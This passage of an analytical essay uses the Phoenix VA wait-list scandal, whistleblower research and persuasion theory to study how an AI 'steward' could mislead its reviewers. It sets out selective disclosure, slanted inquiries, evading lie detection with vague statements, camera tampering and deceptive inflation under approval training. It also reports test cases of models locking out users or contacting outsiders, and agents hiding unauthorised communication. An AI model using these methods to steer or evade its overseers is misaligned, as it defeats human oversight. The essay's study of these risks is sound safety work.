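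Schedulers shortened the recorded waits of returning patients in another way. Suppose a veteran asks on 1 March to see a doctor as soon as possible, and the first opening is on 20 May. The true wait is 80 days. Many schedulers seem to have entered 20 May as the date the veteran wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. In Phoenix's records, 66% of returning patients' primary care appointments showed no wait.

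A patient who really wanted 20 May would leave the same record. An auditor could notice suspiciously many zeros but couldn't tell which were false. The schedulers knew, and the watchdog interviewed more than 65 of them.

Sam Foote, a doctor who directed one of the Phoenix clinics, told a committee of Congress that he had written to the inspector general in October 2013 about a secret waiting list and ten patients who had died while on it (Foote, 2014, *Opening Statement of Samuel Henry Foote M.D*). Investigators came in December, but he says they stopped answering his emails after that. He wrote again in February 2014, contacted the House Veterans' Affairs Committee and reluctantly went public. After a hearing in April, the inspector general expanded the review.

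The watchdog had known about the general problem for much longer, having published 18 reports on faulty scheduling since 2005. In 2010 a senior VA official had also sent a memorandum describing many of the same tricks. So the department's leaders already had information about the problem. Foote named a particular hospital and reported possible deaths, and publicity made the matter hard to ignore. The watchdog later opened investigations at 93 sites, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices*, and confirmed that staff were manipulating waiting times throughout the VA's health service.

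Foote's claims about deaths are harder to assess. He originally alleged that up to 40 veterans might have died while waiting. The watchdog reviewed 3,409 patients and found that delays had badly affected 28, six of whom died, but it could not say that delay had caused the deaths. Foote called this a whitewash and pointed out that 293 of the veterans waiting had died. That number alone doesn't show whether delays caused deaths, because some of several thousand patients would have died whatever the hospital did. Foote was right that the hospital kept patients off the official list, which he could see from his job. To know how waiting had affected them, he would have needed medical records and a comparison with patients who had not waited.

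### How much fraud employees expose

Phoenix is famous because the whistleblowers succeeded. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) give a better idea of how often insiders matter in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. For each case, they read around 800 news items to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. Their choice could differ from the press's. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

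Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator (7%). Dyck and colleagues say this is partly because employees often learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while an outsider has to search for it. The 17% figure may be too low, since a fraud that an employee secretly revealed to a journalist would be credited to the media.

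In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, found a similar pattern in 1,921 cases that its members had investigated around the world. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, more than three times as many as any other method. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered a little over a fifth of all the cases.

Many employees said they suffered retaliation for speaking up. In 45% of Dyck and colleagues' employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These are allegations from unusually serious disputes. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey of American workers in which 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing of any kind said they had suffered retaliation. But 46% of those who had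 seen wrongdoing and kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

Money seems to encourage whistleblowing. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of what it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 had any effect, though their data covered only the first few years.

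All these percentages leave out frauds that nobody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there were by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Andersen collapsed, new auditors, journalists and investors scrutinized these companies more closely. If the companies had been no more dishonest than others beforehand, the extra frauds found among them show how many usually stay hidden. The paper estimates that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 45%. Even this may be too high, because the extra scrutiny would not have revealed every fraud.

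Whistleblowing is among the best ways known to catch corporate fraud, but it still misses most of it. If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose only about one fraud in 18. This estimate is rough because the two studies define fraud somewhat differently. The hidden cases may also be the ones in which no insider understood what was happening or dared to speak.

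### What an insider needs

An insider first needs access to the evidence. Foote knew about the secret list, but he could name only two of the 22 dead patients staff had removed from it, because neither he nor his allies had the computer permissions to print the rest. He also had to understand what he saw. A newly hired scheduler might have taken the false dates for normal procedure, especially if a supervisor had taught her to enter them.

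Next, the report has to reach someone who can act on it and has no reason to bury it. Foote believes the inspector general passed one of his earlier complaints to a regional director who could not act without exposing the whole scandal. He got further with a congressional committee that did not answer to the VA.

Finally, insiders need protection. Foote retired in December 2013, before he went public, so the hospital could no longer demote him. Damian Reese, an analyst who helped expose the manipulated data, still worked there, and Stars and Stripes reports that his performance rating fell after he made his allegations. According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), Katherine Mitchell, a former co-director of emergency care, lost her assignment. Federal law already prohibited reprisals against staff who went to the inspector general. Reese and Mitchell both reached settlements in 2014, but a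 settlement months later does little to reassure a colleague deciding whether to speak now.

### Legal protection at AI companies

California has the most specific whistleblower law for people who work on advanced AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and tell them each month what has happened to their report.

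The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The act lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or private organisations that evaluate AI.

The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. People can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and in some circumstances, such as imminent danger, they can go public. An employer that penalises a whistleblower has to show that it had other grounds. The EU's AI Office opened its own channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

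Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025, and it is still before the US Congress. It would protect staff nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or serious dangers connected with AI, and companies could not make them waive this protection.

These rules would help someone at an AI company who learned that a steward was about to cause a disaster. They would help less with losses that a dashboard doesn't show. For example, if an engineer noticed that a steward was steadily taking decisions away from local councils to speed up housebuilding, this might break no law and endanger nobody's health, so these laws would not clearly cover her report.

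### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

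Two of the three connect their dismissal with such outside contacts. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR investigation. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Both deny sharing company secrets. Wang, the third, says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had earlier asked the company to remove her access.

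OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't check either account.

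A company has good reason to protect its designs, and Signal was not an approved channel. But an employee who helps outside investigators constantly handles sensitive information, so unless the rules are clear, an employer could find fault with almost anyone in that job. Korbak wants companies to set out how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also matter for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company and learn much of what they know from its staff.

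Korbak also says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but dismissals can frighten colleagues even if justified, especially when nobody knows exactly what the offence was. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October to protect the company's whistleblowers. California's list would offer little help to an employee whose only disclosure was to METR, since METR is a private organisation.

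### Fewer people who could refuse

Even good whistleblower laws are useful only if there are people inside the system to protect. At Phoenix, managers who wanted recorded waits to look shorter needed dozens of schedulers to enter the wrong dates. Any of those schedulers could have refused, kept a copy of the records or called the watchdog. An AI system that booked all the appointments could apply a new definition of the "desired date" overnight, without any scheduler's cooperation.

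*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI replaces the workers, people lose this influence even if they keep all their rights.

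*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to people who try to seize power illegally. They have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because too many refused. A leader whose AI systems did the same work and obeyed only him would need far fewer people. The paper is mainly about human plotters, but the loss of potential objectors would be the same if the steward itself were at fault.

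The chance that someone reports a deception can depend heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 65 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁵, or about 73%. If five people know, it is about 10%, and if nobody knows, it is zero.

Real colleagues do not decide independently whether to speak up, so having many of them can be less reassuring than it seems. If everyone in an office enters false dates, each person may conclude that it must be acceptable, or wait for someone else to complain. VA staff had used such tricks for years before Phoenix became a scandal. A large workforce therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will speak up, but silence is almost certain when hardly anyone works there.

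People outside the system would still notice some things. In May 2014 a veteran emailed the inspector general's hotline to say that he had enrolled in Phoenix on 3 April but staff had not put him on the waiting list until 6 May. He knew that his own record was missing a month of waiting, but he could not know that the same thing had happened to hundreds of others, or why.

Computer records could replace some of what human insiders know, and perhaps improve on it. An unalterable log of every change to an appointment would be more complete than any scheduler's memory. The Phoenix hospital, though, had not switched on some of its scheduling system's audit controls, and the inspectors could not tell whether anyone had maliciously altered the data. Logs are a useful safeguard only if the steward cannot edit them or turn them off, and if someone else can understand them.

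### AI systems as whistleblowers

If AI systems do the clerks' work, perhaps they could also do the whistleblowing. They would have access to the evidence, would often understand it, and would have no income to lose. Some have already reported wrongdoing in tests. Anthropic's report on the safety testing of Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes invented situations in which the model found serious wrongdoing by its users, had access to tools such as email, and had been told to act boldly. It sometimes locked users out of systems or wrote to journalists and the police. In one example, it emailed US regulators about falsified clinical trial data.

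Whether a model blows the whistle depends heavily on the circumstances. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) placed models in various staged cases of misconduct and recorded how often they alerted outsiders without being told to. Rates differed widely between model families. Models alerted outsiders substantially more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when the task was more complex or when they were given a detailed workflow and more tools for doing other things.

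Those results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use AI systems to watch a steward, since the steward might write those systems' instructions and organise their work. It could keep the rate of reporting low by giving each system a demanding task and a detailed procedure to follow, without having to forbid reporting.

Models also report things that are not wrong. When Anthropic tested 14 models with *Petri* (2025), a tool in which one AI tests others in invented situations, some tried to report companies for dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. A human employee would be unlikely to call a regulator about sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

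False reports could become a serious burden even if they were rare. Suppose AI systems handle ten million tasks a day and 1,000 of them involve real misconduct. If the systems report 90% of the real cases and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones, they produce 900 justified reports and about 10,000 false ones, so about one report in 12 is justified. That rate would be good enough if each inquiry took little work compared with the harm it might prevent, but there would still be nearly 11,000 inquiries to conduct every day. A society short of human officials would be tempted to let the steward's own systems decide which reports to read.

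Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission. For now, it asks Claude to rule this out almost entirely, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough and sees no arrangements in society for such reports. It does want Claude to report dangerous behaviour by other AIs to the people responsible for Claude. Whether this helps with a steward depends on whether those people are independent of the steward.

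The reporters may also share the steward's faults. Two systems with similar training could both regard the same loss as unimportant, so neither would report it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were simpler questions with known answers, so the study does not directly show how far models would agree about misconduct, but it is a reason not to treat several AI reporters as independent witnesses.

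Similar systems might also cover for one another. KJZZ recounts that in the summer's attacks, OpenAI's agents communicated without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. Human employees can cover for one another too, but they have different upbringings, friends and consciences, and any one of them may leave and talk. Thousands of copies of one model vary much less.

AI reporters could be more useful if a separate organisation trained and ran them and their reports went straight to human investigators. The investigators could test these systems by planting known cases of misconduct among ordinary work, along with innocent cases that look suspicious, and counting how many of each kind the systems report. A system that recognised the planted cases could behave well only on those, so the cases would need to be hard to tell from real work. The investigators would also need people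 who know that work well enough to invent convincing cases and judge the reports.

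## How a steward can steer reviewers without lying

A panel of reviewers might study a steward's record for a year and conclude that the steward governs well. If the steward kept the archives, picked the case files and arranged the interviews, this conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bad steward with the same control could also have shown the panel a favourable record and might have won its approval.

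Suppose the panel initially gives the steward a 50% chance of being good, and a good steward wins approval 90% of the time. If a bad steward also wins approval 90% of the time, an approved steward still has a 50% chance of being good, so the panel has learned nothing from the year of work. If a bad steward wins approval only 30% of the time, that chance rises to 75%. To know which case they are in, reviewers need to know how much the steward shaped their evidence. If they have to take the steward's word for it, they are assuming that the steward is honest, which is what they meant to test.

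This circularity is a matter of degree. An independent channel, like Liu Shaoqi's relatives in Hunan, makes it harder for a bad steward to pass review, even if most of the evidence still comes from the steward. Research on reading an AI's motives from its internal workings could also give reviewers a reason to trust the AI that doesn't depend on what it says.

A steward might be able to steer reviewers through *selective disclosure*, which means influencing a judgement by choosing which true information to produce and show. The SS at Theresienstadt, by contrast, deceived people with false appearances, and the schedulers in Phoenix did so with false dates.

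In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI systems could come to mislead people without anyone planning it. He points out that a system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but can't learn in the same way how to help Bob work out whether he should. He expects similar problems elsewhere. Advisers might manipulate investors into thinking their money has had an effect, and police forces might suppress complaints to make people feel safe. For a while people would notice such problems and improve the proxies, but he thinks doing so would eventually become too complex for human reasoning.

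### Videos that people rate as acceptable

In the comments on that essay, Christiano discussed a simple safeguard with Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI. Developers could train an AI to take actions it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. Christiano thought this would probably stop AIs from killing people. He worried more that the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because seeing the problem would require understanding facts beyond human comprehension.

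Shulman objected that such an AI might tamper with the camera. He quoted Christiano's earlier writing, which noted that far fewer constraints apply to what reaches a sensor than to what the world is like. Producing a good picture can therefore be much easier than making the world good. People could catch the tampering if they understood everything the AI did, but its plans might be too complicated to follow. For example, it might work with an outside attacker who corrupted the camera on its behalf.

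Christiano replied that he was describing only the failures he thought most likely. He expected people to avoid overt failures, such as compromised sensors, for a long time, even without solving the deeper problem. He argued that most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate stages with "hints of corruption" that a weaker AI could recognise and mark down. He accepted that this would eventually break down, but thought it would happen quite late. Shulman doubted that this halfway state, with overt failures avoided but the deeper problem unsolved, would last. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to reverse the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly all control.

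Christiano's reply has some historical support. Clarke (2020) notes in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that people who tamper with measurements tend to be caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system of managing by crime figures. Clarke thinks this is because outsiders can partly understand how human institutions work, and that tampering may be harder to catch in AI systems. In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed, arguing that researchers can look inside an AI system more easily than inside a person's head, so replacing one official with one AI need not hide anything. But Shah granted that one AI that replaced a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was, and a steward would be closer to that case.

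Early signs also help only if someone acts on them, and the VA had years of warnings before Phoenix became a scandal. Christiano's reply concerns only corrupted sensors. If a steward puts accurate cameras only where things are going well, reviewers will find no corrupted sensors.

### Asking the system what it knows

Perhaps reviewers could ask the AI. If it can predict what a tampered-with camera will show, it must in some sense contain information about the tampering. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how to get an AI to reveal such information.

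The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate these predicted videos, and the AI learns to carry out plans whose videos they would rate highly. A plan too complicated for people to follow might replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look just as good as if the real diamond were safe.

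Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough AI might fool every camera, and they consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They would prefer to train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that uses what the AI has already worked out to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

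People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the right answer, such as when a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A *direct translator* puts what the AI knows into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and then the human simulator gives that person's wrong answer. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it makes the same mistake.

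ARC later ran a prize for ideas, and one suggestion in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary more without being more accurate.

In its 2021 report, ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 researchers would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) still described the problem as unsolved. As of late 2026, no method seems to have met ARC's standard of working even in the worst case.

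Questions about a society are harder than questions about a vault. People know what it means for a diamond to be in a room, but they might disagree about whether the residents of a town still run their own lives, even if they had all the facts. Reviewers could ask narrower questions, such as whether a housing office discouraged people from applying. But a steward that answered like a human simulator would tell them what they would have concluded anyway.

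### An inquiry designed to win approval

Even a steward that never made a false statement or hid a result could influence reviewers by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but has to report the full result. The judge knows all this and reasons perfectly. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to a steward and its reviewers.

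Suppose 30 of every 100 policies the steward proposes are good. Reviewers approve a policy if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being good. The steward wants every policy approved. Before looking into any policy, it commits to an inquiry that always reports good policies as good and reports bad policies as good three times in seven.

All 30 good policies then get a good report, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A policy with a good report therefore has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for approval. The table compares this with two other inquiries.

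| Inquiry | Policies approved | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| One that reveals everything | 30% | 100% |
| The steward's | 60% | 70% |

Without an inquiry, reviewers would reject every policy and be right about the 70 bad ones. With the steward's inquiry, they correctly approve the 30 good policies and correctly reject 40 bad ones, so they are still right about 70. Reading the reports has not made them right more often, but the steward has won twice as many approvals as under full disclosure.

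An inquiry like this need not look suspicious. The steward could survey residents six months after a policy begins instead of two years after. If good policies always look good by six months, but only four out of seven bad ones have shown harm, the survey has exactly the pattern the steward needs, even if every answer in it is true.

The reviewers know how the inquiry works and allow for it, but the steward can still steer them. If they reason correctly, their beliefs must average out to the 30% they started with, but within that limit the steward can spread those beliefs however it likes. Here, out of 100 policies, reviewers see a 50% chance that each of 60 is good and no chance for the other 40, which averages 30%. The steward loses nothing from a bad report, since reviewers would have rejected the policy anyway. The result doesn't depend on reviewers approving when they are exactly undecided.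 If the inquiry passed only two in five bad policies, a good report would mean a 52% chance that the policy is good, and reviewers would approve 58% of policies.

The steward gains from a slanted inquiry because approval is all or nothing, so reviewers could protect themselves by approving policies by degrees. As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, slanting brings no gain if the response rises linearly with confidence. Suppose reviewers let each policy run in a share of towns equal to their confidence in it. With the steward's slanted inquiry, 60 policies would each run in half the towns, and with full disclosure, 30 would run in all of them. The totals are equal, so the steward would gain nothing by slanting, though it would have no particular reason to be informative either.

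Alternatively, the reviewers could commit to a higher standard. If they approved only policies with at least a 90% chance of being good, the steward's best inquiry would let through just over three of the 70 bad ones, and the reviewers would be right about 97% of the time. This works only if they would actually reject a policy they thought was 80% likely to be good.

### How well the model fits a steward

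The model assumes the steward cares about approval, not about whether a policy is good. Bentham's Bulldog hopes for a steward that isn't like this, but selection by approval would push it that way, much as selection by dashboard scores would.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result of an inquiry. Later work suggests that this assumption matters less than it appears to, so the model may still apply to a steward that could quietly drop a bad result. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) finds that a patient sender who deals with receivers repeatedly can do nearly as well as one who can't distort or conceal results, provided receivers think the drawbacks of lying might nearly outweigh the benefits for that sender.

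*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) comes closer to ordinary selective disclosure. Under certain conditions, a sender who privately repeats an inquiry and shows only the best result can do as well as one who commits to a single inquiry in advance. In the example above, the steward could use a stricter inquiry that passes only 24% of bad policies. If it ran this inquiry twice on each policy and showed any favourable result, about 43% of bad policies would pass, the same three in seven as before. Reviewers who believed it had run the inquiry only once would take a favourable report to mean a 64% chance that the policy was good, when the true chance was 50%. They could prevent this by requiring the steward to register every inquiry with an outside body before starting it.

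People may also be unable to reason as the model requires. One objection in the discussion of *bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post in which an economist applies the model to persuasive AI, is that people can hardly ever list all the possible states of the world. This makes the exact figures unrealistic, but it shouldn't reassure reviewers, because people who can't reason perfectly about an inquiry's design are usually easier to mislead.

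### Adding an independent check

The same example can be extended to test a seemingly obvious remedy, a second source of information. This extension is simple arithmetic and does not come from Kamenica and Gentzkow. Suppose an independent check exposes each bad policy with probability *q*, regardless of the result of the steward's inquiry, and never flags a good one. Everyone knows *q*, and the steward can redesign its inquiry to account for it. The other assumptions stay the same.

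Let *x* be the share of bad policies that the inquiry reports as good. Of every 100 policies, 70*x*(1 − *q*) are bad ones that get a good report and escape the check. Reviewers will approve policies with good reports as long as these bad ones don't outnumber the 30 good ones, so the steward has to keep *x*(1 − *q*) at or below 3/7. With a better check, a larger share of the bad policies can be reported as good.

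| Chance that the check exposes a bad policy | Bad policies reported as good | Of these, exposed by the check | Bad policies approved | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 70 | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 86% |

Until the check reaches 4/7, the steward cancels out its whole benefit by reporting more bad policies as good. At 4/7 the steward is already reporting every bad policy as good, so reviewers gain from any further improvement in the check.

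If the steward could not adapt and had to keep its original inquiry, a check with a 40% chance of success would expose 12 of the 30 bad policies that had good reports, and reviewers would be right 82% of the time instead of 70%. Reviewers would therefore do better to make the steward settle its methods before they choose their check.

Min and Ederer (2025) prove a closely related result in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, for a check that flags false statements instead of bad policies. With the numbers used here, this check also leaves both sides exactly as well off as before until its success rate passes 4/7. Above that rate, the sender sometimes reports a good policy as bad. If the check flags this lie, reviewers learn that the policy is good, and if it doesn't, they are still just willing to approve. At a success rate of 0.8, the paper's formulas imply that reviewers would be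 right about 83% of the time.

A steward could escape this kind of check by avoiding false statements. Min and Ederer show that lie detection, however accurate, has no effect if the sender may use vague statements, such as "this policy is either good or bad." The sender says this about every good policy and just enough of the bad ones, and it is never false. So fact-checkers would protect a society only against a steward that made definite claims.

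A check works better if it can confirm good policies as well as expose bad ones. When a check that only looks for faults finds none, the policy looks slightly better, and the steward can exploit that. Min and Ederer show that if a check reveals the truth either way, the sender (here, the steward) has no reason to change its behaviour. Suppose such a check succeeds 40% of the time. Reviewers are then right in all of those cases and in 70% of the others, or 82% overall. Real inspectors can rarely prove that a policy is good, but the result is still a reason to have them look for evidence of success as well as failure.

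Reviewers are also better off if the steward shares some of their aims. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) finds that when interests are partly aligned, even a small chance of detecting lies makes complete honesty possible, though not certain. A weak check could therefore help a lot if the steward is fairly good but not at all if the steward is bad, and reviewers may not know which kind they have. Competition between AI advisers, discussed in a later section, might also reveal facts that a single steward would omit.

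### Why subordinates tell the boss what the boss believes

Firms also have to judge work that figures capture only in part. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy asked when a manager's judgement improves on objective measures. A manager can reward useful work that the figures miss and refuse to reward tricks that inflate them. But a court cannot verify a manager's opinion, so employees have to trust the firm to pay a bonus it could save money by withholding. The firm will keep its word only if losing that trust would cost it more than the bonus.

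Baker and his colleagues found that judgement and figures sometimes work together when neither would work alone. But good figures can make judgement unworkable. A firm that could manage quite well on figures alone has less to lose by breaking its promises, so employees stop believing them. In a roughly similar way, if a steward's dashboard seemed good enough to run the country on, a government would lose little by ignoring reviewers' verdicts, and reviewers who expected that would have less reason to work hard on them.

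Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how a manager's judgement can distort what employees report. A manager who can't see the truth directly judges an employee's report partly by whether it matches the manager's own impression. An employee who can guess that impression does best by shading the report towards it. This happens even if the manager dislikes flattery, and it gets worse as the rewards get larger. The firm can get franker reports by making pay depend less on the manager's assessment, but employees then have less reason to work to find things out.

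Suppose a steward's data suggest that 60% of a town's residents would like to move but feel unable to. The steward expects reviewers to put the figure at about 20% after a few visits. If reviewers mark down reports that differ sharply from what they saw, the steward would score better by choosing a definition of "unable" that gives 30%. The reviewers would then think the report confirmed what they saw, although it mostly reflected the steward's guess about what they had concluded. The ARC report's human simulator would make the same mistake, also because people reward it for agreeing with them.

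Even a steward that wanted exactly what reviewers want might not be frank. Min and Ederer describe a 2001 model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser who shares the listener's preferences sometimes lies to protect a reputation for honesty, so that the listener will believe its later advice. A steward worried about seeming biased might withhold the unwelcome advice that Bentham's Bulldog expects to be most valuable.

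### Training on what people can see

An AI system can end up behaving like this without understanding reviewers' psychology. *Approval training* means training a system on people's ratings of its behaviour. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the system's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. Lang and colleagues analyse what happens when raters see only part of what the system did.

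In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer whichever case seems better. With enough ratings, training selects behaviour that looks as good as possible to the rater, which may differ from the behaviour that is best. Lang and colleagues prove that when the two differ, the trained system must have at least one of two faults compared with the best possible system. (They assume that a given state of the world always produces the same observation.)

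A system shows *deceptive inflation* when it looks better to the rater than the best system would, and the rater overestimates it more than they would the best system. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages in the log, which is all the user sees. If the user is optimistic about logs without errors, training teaches the assistant to suppress the error messages. In simulations, the assistant switched to logging errors openly at the level of user suspicion that the theory predicted.

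*Overjustification* is when a system gets raters to underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much work got done, the supervisor learns more about that work, but the student gets less out of the meeting.

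An invented example shows how reviewers can swap one fault for the other. Suppose people train a steward on reviewers' scores for how it runs towns. If a town's file contains no complaints and no detailed explanation, reviewers can't tell whether the town is well run (worth 10 points) or has a hidden problem (worth −10). In a town with a problem, the steward can admit it and start fixing it, which is worth 4. In a well-run town, it can prove its success with exhaustive paperwork, but this takes so much staff time that the result is worth only 5. In both cases, reviewers can see the true value.

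| Reviewers' suspicion that a quiet file hides a problem | Score for a quiet file | Town with a problem | Well-run town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | Steward hides it | Steward leaves the file quiet |
| 28% | 4.4 | Steward hides it | Steward produces paperwork |
| 40% | 2 | Steward admits it | Steward produces paperwork |

The steward hides problems from trusting reviewers (deceptive inflation) and does unnecessary paperwork for suspicious ones (overjustification). With these numbers, no level of suspicion avoids both. Suspicion is still better in this example, because hiding a problem loses 14 points and unnecessary paperwork loses five, but which is better depends on how common each kind of town is.

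Lang and colleagues show that both faults would disappear if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves in every situation. Such a rater could even give correct ratings without observing anything. This is a mathematical form of the same circularity, because reviewers who knew that much about a steward would have little need to review it.

In some ways the model makes the raters' task too easy. It assumes that the system can affect what they see only by changing the world, not by telling them directly what it has done, but a steward would probably write many of the reports itself. The proofs also concern an idealised process with unlimited ratings, so they don't show how serious these faults would be in practice. In experiments discussed in the next section, training of this kind did mislead human raters.

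One possible remedy is to design training around what raters can see and what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases. Their method found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. The method requires an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, though small errors in that model do little harm if the ratings contain enough information. Sometimes they don't contain enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the user minds the suppression.

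Lang and colleagues also mention combining many easy ratings based on partial evidence with a few more laborious ones based on full evidence. A society could do this by having people thoroughly investigate a few of the steward's decisions, chosen at random, using their own records and witnesses. As with surprise inspections, this works only if the steward can't predict which decisions will be chosen.

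## Systems trained on human approval: evidence that they mislead their judges

Developers have far fewer ratings than the theorem of Lang and colleagues assumes, and the ratings often come from people in a hurry. Finding out what AI systems learn from these ratings takes experiments.

### How training can reward hidden errors

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three usual steps in training a language model on human approval. First, people rate a set of the model's answers, for instance by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second system, called a *reward model*, to predict such ratings, because asking a person about every answer would take too long. Finally, they adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Nothing in this procedure requires an answer to be true.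 If raters notice an error, the answer scores badly and the model becomes less likely to produce similar ones. If they miss it, the answer can score as well as a correct one, so training also reinforces whatever made the error hard to notice.

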